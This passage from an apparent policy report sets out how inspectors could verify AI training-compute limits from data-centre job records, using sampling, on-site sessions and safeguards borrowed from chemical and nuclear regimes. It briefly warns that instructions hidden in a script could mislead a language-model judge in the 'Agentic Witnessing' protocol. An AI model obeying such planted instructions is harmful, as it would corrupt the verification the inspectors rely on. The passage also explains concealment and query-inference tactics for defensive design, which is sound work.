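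Cankaya describes a stricter test that could show whether an idle machine is holding a hidden model. Inspectors fill its memory with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it within a short time limit. If a model were taking up memory, the machine couldn't hold all the data and would have to fetch some pieces from somewhere slower. The test would take tens of minutes for a group of servers, or hours if it included their drives. Amodo has begun experiments with memory wiping, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that inspectors can use timing over a network to tell one server's memory from its neighbour's.

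### Choosing what to test

Inspectors can't re-run every job or visit every node, so they have to sample. If a share p of the units is false and every test gives the right answer, the chance that n random tests find at least one false unit is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of units that are false | What it would mean for the example cluster | Tests needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
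| 16.1% | A run at the limit at 40% utilisation | 18 |
| 10.7% | A run at the limit at 60% utilisation | 27 |
| 6.4% | A run at the limit at peak speed | 46 |
| 1% | 432,000 chip-hours | 299 |
| 0.1% | 43,200 chip-hours | 2,995 |

The number of tests needed depends on the share of records that is false and hardly at all on the size of the cluster. A cluster ten times as large would need the same 27 tests to detect falsification at the same 10.7 per cent rate.

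Inspectors are much more likely to detect a large forbidden run if they sample node-hours (hours on individual nodes) rather than job records. Suppose the cluster ran 100,000 jobs over 5.4 million node-hours, and the host disguised a forbidden run as one of those jobs. If inspectors picked 27 job records at random, they would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of picking the false one. If they picked 27 node-hours at random, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one from the forbidden run, because it used 10.7 per cent of the total. Sampling by node-hour also covers machines that the host listed as idle or broken, which have no job record to pick.

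The host must commit to the records before it learns which units inspectors will test, or it could make those few records accurate and falsify the rest. Lin and Zhang's market combines each receipt with a random number published only after the receipt has entered the log, and the result determines whether an audit follows. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody influenced the choice. The host might also worry that inspectors would pick the jobs whose secrets interested them most. To prevent this, both sides could contribute to the random number, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*. Each side commits to a value, both reveal their values, and the combination decides the sample.

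Some evidence disappears if nobody collects it at the time. Months later, inspectors can still choose which stored traffic to examine, but they can't go back and check whether a node was working on 19 July. For that, they would need meters running throughout the period and a few unannounced visits.

The sample results also affect the unexplained time. The account at the start of this section listed 78 per cent of capacity as jobs supported by tests, but inspectors would have tested only some of that time. If they tested 300 random samples from it and all passed, they could be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the job time was false. That would raise the possible hidden time from 12 per cent of capacity to about 12.8 per cent. If they tested only 27 samples and all passed, up to 10.5 per cent of the job time could still be false at the same confidence level, and the possible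 hidden time would rise to about 20 per cent of capacity. A run at the limit would then fit in the hidden time even at 40 per cent utilisation.

Real tests also miss some false units and fail some honest ones. If each test caught only half of the false units, inspectors would need 55 samples instead of 27 to find the same run. False alarms are harder to deal with. If a test wrongly failed 5 per cent of honest units, 27 tests on an honest cluster would have a 75 per cent chance of at least one failure. Lin and Zhang find that whether audits can work in their market depends on the ratio of false alarms to correct detections. In their example, no audit rate works if the judge wrongly flags more than 0.9 per cent of honest jobs.

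## Conducting the examination and settling discrepancies

Genuine records sometimes fail a test, so inspectors need a way to question the host before they draw conclusions. The host must be able to answer without revealing its customers' secrets. Nobody appears to have published a procedure for doing this with job records, but chemical and nuclear inspectors have detailed rules for similar disputes.

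### The session from notice to report

Suppose the session opens on Monday 5 October, a week after the 90 days end, in a room at the data centre with no phones or network connection. The host sends its Slurm administrator and a records officer who can open commitments. A technician from a neutral state also attends. The agreement would determine who employs the inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspect each other directly in 95 per cent of bilateral treaties, while multilateral treaties use an international organisation's inspectors about half the time.

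| Step | Who is present | Whose computer does the work | What may leave the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and freeze | Host's staff only | Host's | Hashes of the frozen files |
| Delivery of the redacted records | Everyone | Host's supplies the file; the inspectors' and the technician's receive it | Nothing |
| Automatic checks | Everyone | All three, running the same program | A pass or fail for each check |
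| Questions | Everyone | All three, for agreed queries only | Nothing until the report |
| Selected disclosures | One inspector, the records officer and the technician | All three | One agreed answer per question |
| Report | Everyone | Inspectors' drafts it; host's checks it | The report, once both sides have signed it |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, covers inspections that one state requests because it suspects another of cheating. The suspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches its border. The state must start logging every vehicle that leaves the site no later than 12 hours after the team arrives. An administrator can delete a log in seconds, much faster than anyone can load chemicals onto a truck, so the freeze on deletion should apply from the first of the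 90 days. When notice arrives, the host copies its job database, repair history and system logs, and immediately sends the inspectors hashes of the copies.

The session starts with a briefing. For routine inspections, India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to three hours for a briefing on the plant, its safety rules and any limits on access. In a data centre, the host would describe outages, software updates and the fields it had withheld, then hand over the file.

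The three computers rebuild the Merkle tree, look for contradictions and add up each customer's chip-hours. Cankaya recommends at least three machines for such work: one that the host trusts, one that the inspectors trust and one from a third party. If their results differ, nothing leaves the room until the technician finds out why. Both sides approve the checking program in advance and review it whenever Slurm changes.

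The inspectors then give the host a list of the records that failed, identified only by their redacted labels. Customers' staff do not attend, because their presence would reveal who they work for. If the host's answer doesn't resolve a discrepancy, the host may have to disclose more. Under the Convention, inspectors are to begin with the least intrusive procedure they consider acceptable and go further only if necessary.

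Under the Convention, the inspected state sees a draft report within 20 days of the inspection and can ask inspectors to remove confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons. The report must also assess how much access and cooperation the state gave. A report on job records should likewise list every field the host refused to open and give both sides' accounts of any disputed finding.

### Copies, reading rooms and query services

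The session above lets inspectors read the records on site. An agreement could instead give them a copy to take away, or a query service that returns only agreed answers.

| Form of access | What inspectors can do | Main risk to the host | Main drawback for inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to take away | Run any analysis, for as long as they like | Someone leaks the file or matches it with other data | The host will demand heavier redactions |
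| Reading on site | Run their own tools during the session | Someone memorises or smuggles out details | Time is short, and the host may see what interests them |
| Query service | Ask questions from an agreed list | Several answers together reveal a hidden record | They can't notice a pattern that nobody thought to ask about |

Reading on site seems best for the redacted file. It lets inspectors look for patterns that nobody predicted, with less risk of a leak than giving them a copy. Inspectors would still need to be searched at the door, because the whole file could fit on a memory card. A query service suits the fields that the host has withheld, where inspectors usually need only one fact, such as whether two customer labels refer to the same company.

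With a copy, inspectors could examine the records again when better methods became available. Cankaya values this because a cheat can't be sure what future software will detect. But Baker and colleagues suggest storing sensitive data for only a short time, perhaps days, if nobody has found a discrepancy. Commitments allow a compromise for job records, in which the agreement sets a period when inspectors may ask the host for the records again.

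### How two totals can reveal one job

Suppose a query service gives only totals. Inspectors ask for the total chip-hours of all jobs that ended in August and get 11,402,760. They then ask for the same total without jobs on more than 1,000 nodes and get 5,504,520. The difference, 5,898,240, is the exact size of Northlake's 30-day job, because it was the only job in the group on more than 1,000 nodes.

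The service could refuse to give any total that covers fewer than ten jobs. That wouldn't help here, because both totals cover hundreds. It could also refuse a question if the group of jobs differs from an earlier group by fewer than ten. This would block the second question, but inspectors could get round the rule. Let P and Q be separate groups of ten small jobs, and let J be Northlake's job. The inspectors ask for three totals:

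1. P and J together
2. Q alone
3. P and Q together

Adding the first two answers and subtracting the third gives the size of J. Each group contains at least ten jobs and differs from each of the others by at least ten jobs, so the service would answer all three questions.

A minimum group size should apply to customers as well as jobs, since ten jobs may all belong to one company. Even then, the total for one huge job and nine tiny ones is almost the size of the huge job.

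Each yes-or-no answer reveals less. Baker and colleagues treat a single yes or no as the safest output for a compliance test, and warn that even a few kilobytes could leak algorithms or small amounts of data. But if inspectors can choose the threshold, they can ask whether a job exceeds 21.6 million chip-hours, then halve the remaining range with each further question. Sixteen answers would give the job's size to within 1,000 chip-hours.

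The agreement should therefore fix the questions' thresholds as well as their wording, and limit the number of questions. The limit has to cover all inspection teams together, because they could combine their answers. Before the period begins, the host can test whether the agreed questions would together reveal any single job. Inspectors could have a few extra questions for surprises. The host could refuse to answer these, but the report would record the refusal.

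### What the chemical weapons rules offer

Part X lists measures that a state may take to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Most have an equivalent for job records.

| Measure in Part X | Equivalent for job records | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers and covering equipment | Withholding fields such as the job name | A cover still shows an object's size and shape; a closed field shows nothing |
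| Testing samples only for listed chemicals and their breakdown products | A yes-or-no answer about a hidden script | The same training script is legal below the limit and illegal above it |
| Random selective access, in which inspectors choose a set number or percentage of buildings | Inspectors choose a set number of jobs to examine more fully | One job may contain the whole violation |
| Admitting only individual inspectors to some areas | One inspector attends when the host opens a field | A script may be too long and complex for one person to judge |
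| Logging off computers | None | The computers hold the evidence |

Random selective access protects the host because inspectors see only part of the site, and it protects the inspectors because the host doesn't know which part they will choose. With job records, inspectors should choose by node-hour, so that they are most likely to pick the largest jobs.

The most useful rule to copy is that a state that gives less than full access must make "every reasonable effort" to address the inspectors' concern in another way. If the host refused to open a training script, for example, it might offer detailed power readings or re-run part of the job.

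The analogy with chemical weapons inspections is weakest on what counts as a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same GPUs can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The rules for challenge inspections also hadn't been tested in practice by 2021, because no state had requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to request an inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally, and they recommend automatic triggers so that an inspection doesn't depend on an accusation. For scheduler records, any discrepancy above an agreed size could automatically start the next stage of an investigation.

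### How nuclear inspectors compare records with measurements

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) routinely examines operators' records. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear sites in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

IAEA (2022) explains in its safeguards glossary that operators keep two main sets of records. Accounting records show how much nuclear material is in each area and every change to that amount. Operating records show how the plant ran, such as how much heat a reactor produced. Inspectors check the two sets against each other and against supporting documents such as delivery notes. They then calculate how much material should be present and compare that with what they can count, weigh or otherwise measure. The difference is known as material unaccounted for:

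Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a plant started with 500 kg, received 200 kg and shipped 150 kg, it should have 550 kg. If a physical check found 547 kg, 3 kg would be unaccounted for.

For job records, the scheduler's entries correspond to the accounting records, and the repair history and power readings to the operating records. Inspectors can count accelerators individually, like sealed fuel rods, so any difference is a sign of a problem. Chip-hours are more like uranium powder, because measurement error will always leave some unaccounted for.

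The IAEA's glossary also describes methods of concealment that a dishonest host could adapt. An operator might take material, record the smaller amount honestly and hope that measurement error hides the loss, much as a host could leave a forbidden run in the cluster's unexplained time. An operator might instead leave the missing material on the books, which only a measurement would expose. A host that inflates the number of accelerators recorded for a job does much the same. A third method is to use unverified corrections to bring the difference to a convenient figure, so inspectors should check every repair to a runaway job, however routine it looks.

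The comparison with nuclear inspections fails when inspectors need to measure again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA responds to some ambiguous findings by repeating the whole physical inventory, which is slow and expensive but possible because the uranium is still there. Data-centre inspectors who question a July job record in October can recount the accelerators, but they can't measure again what the accelerators did in July.

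### Innocent explanations

The IAEA uses the term "discrepancy" for an inconsistency within an operator's records, or between the records and other evidence. *Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a report from the US Pacific Northwest Laboratory, states that discrepancies normally have innocent causes. The same is probably true of discrepancies in job records.

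| Cause | What inspectors would notice | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Clock drift | Power rises a few minutes before jobs start | Time-synchronisation logs, and a similar shift in other jobs at the time |
| Requeued job | Several entries for one job, or a total that is too low | The restart count, the duplicate entries and a node failure at the same minute |
| Failed node | A node draws little power during a job | The repair history, the replaced part and the technician's log |
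| Software bug | Duplicate jobs or impossible durations | The developer's bug report, and the same error on a test machine running the same version |
| Lost database message | A job with no end time or a duration of zero | The accounting daemon's log and the controller's own log |

The host wrote many of these records itself, so each explanation of a discrepancy should include at least one piece of evidence from another source, such as an inspector's power meter or a supplier's invoice.

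### From an explanation to "unresolved"

Suppose customer C-58 (Northlake) also has job 41366, which started on 20 July on 4,096 accelerators and which the host declared as inference. Its record gives a duration of zero, but the inspectors' meters show that its nodes were busy for 25 days, or 2.5 million chip-hours. If the job was really training, Northlake's total would rise from 5.9 to 8.4 million chip-hours, enough to exceed the limit at 40 per cent utilisation.

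The inspectors first ask for an explanation. The host replies that a database fault on 14 August lost the completion message, and that the zero comes from Slurm's fix for runaway jobs. The host froze its logs when it received notice, and they show the fault. The power readings also fall at the time the controller's log shows the job ending. This evidence settles how long the job ran, but not what type of work it did.

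The host then opens one more field, which should be the least revealing one that could answer the question. The original JobID would be a poor choice because it would reveal the secret number used to make every other label. The submission command is more useful. A command that started a program called serve_chat.sh, for example, would support the host's account. The host committed to this text in July, so it can't have changed the text in October, but a user could have given a training script a misleading name.

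If doubt remains, the three computers examine the full record, including the script, in a sealed environment like the secure room for checking network traffic. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Someone could hide instructions in the script to mislead the model, so the two sides might prefer a human expert. Baker and colleagues suggest admitting people in stages, starting with the host's employees who know the work and ending with the inspectors if necessary.

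If none of this settles the question, the finding is "unresolved". Inspectors should then count job 41366 as training when they add up Northlake's work, though this doesn't mean that the host is guilty. According to Moran and Cooley's *Unifying Questions, Inconsistencies, Discrepancies, and Anomalies* (2017), the IAEA considers unresolved findings when it evaluates everything it knows about a state. States could respond to an unresolved job by testing the cluster more heavily in the next period. Baker and colleagues also mention switching off clusters during an investigation in extreme cases, and imposing partial penalties to stop a state from building up a large violation out of many ambiguous ones.

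A host that can't open a commitment at all has failed the check outright and should not get the benefit of these stages.

### When a cheat blames a malfunction

A host that knows inspectors will accept "the database crashed" can arrange a crash. Cankaya warns that easy excuses weaken deterrence, but that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on stages of disclosure that end with each problem being attributed to error or malice. Attributing every problem may be too much to expect, since some logs will be missing for reasons nobody can establish.

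An agreed error allowance would limit how much a host could gain from excuses. Inspectors would count any chip-hours above it as unexplained, whatever reason the host gave. For the example cluster, the allowance might be 0.5 per cent of capacity, or 216,000 chip-hours in each 90-day period. A host that used the whole allowance for a hidden run in every period would need eight years to reach the limit at 40 per cent utilisation, and more than three years even at the chips' peak rate.

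Inspectors could ignore very small discrepancies individually, provided they still added them up. When the IAEA tells states about transfers of material that it can't match, it leaves out amounts below about 0.002 of a "significant quantity". A full significant quantity is roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. The same fraction, 0.002, of a 6.9-million-chip-hour run is about 14,000 chip-hours.

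The pattern of faults is also evidence. If a bug affected 1 per cent of records at random, the chance of it affecting all three of a host's largest jobs would be one in a million. Damage to those three records would therefore need more explanation than the same number of faults scattered among small jobs.

Inspectors' equipment also needs an allowance for faults. A dishonest inspector could program a computer in the sealed environment to fail whenever a secret had a certain value, so that each failure passed on one bit of information. Cankaya therefore proposes agreeing on a fault rate above which the host could treat faults as suspicious.

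### A rehearsal on a cooperating cluster

The two sides should try the procedure before relying on it, and a 1967 US field test is a good model. American inspectors watched staff at government plants dismantle 40 real nuclear weapons and 32 fakes, according to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). Different teams had different levels of access, and specialists counted the secrets that each level exposed.

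At the lowest level, 34 classified items became visible and 49 per cent of the inspectors' judgements were correct, compared with the 56 per cent they would have got right by calling every weapon real. At the highest level, accuracy rose to 81 per cent, but 112 classified items became visible. The inspectors did much worse in the laboratory. Staff there secretly interfered with 187 of 504 sample operations, and the inspectors detected seven of these cases, mostly because equipment failed or the staff made a mistake.

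A rehearsal for job records could use a cluster of about 2,000 accelerators for 30 days, with the customers' consent:

1. A red team plants 60 false records, 12 for each of the five ways of hiding a run. It actually runs the hidden work, so that the power readings are real. Some of the false records come with a prepared story about a malfunction.
2. A referee keeps a sealed list of the false records and of every genuine fault. The cluster also has a week with no false records, which the inspectors don't know about.
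3. Three inspection teams go through the whole session, each with a different level of redaction. They have to be separate, because people can't forget what they saw in a fuller file.
4. Outside analysts receive the same redacted files, along with press releases, model release dates and other public information. They try to name the customers and models.

| Result | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Detections | Share of false records that inspectors find, by type and by chip-hours |
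| Accepted excuses | False records that inspectors attribute to a malfunction |
| False alarms | Honest records that inspectors question, and the number still "unresolved" at the end |
| Customers identified | Correct names from analysts with the file, minus those from analysts with public information alone |
| Models identified | The same comparison for models |

If a team found 80 per cent of the 60 false records, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. The results by type would be much less precise, because there are only 12 records of each type.

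The inspectors shouldn't judge how much the files reveal, because inspectors in the 1967 test recognised only 56 per cent of the classified information in front of them. The agency also recommended another full test, using the actual facilities and types of weapon, before any foreign inspectors arrived. For job records, that would mean repeating the rehearsal on the host's own cluster, with its version of Slurm.
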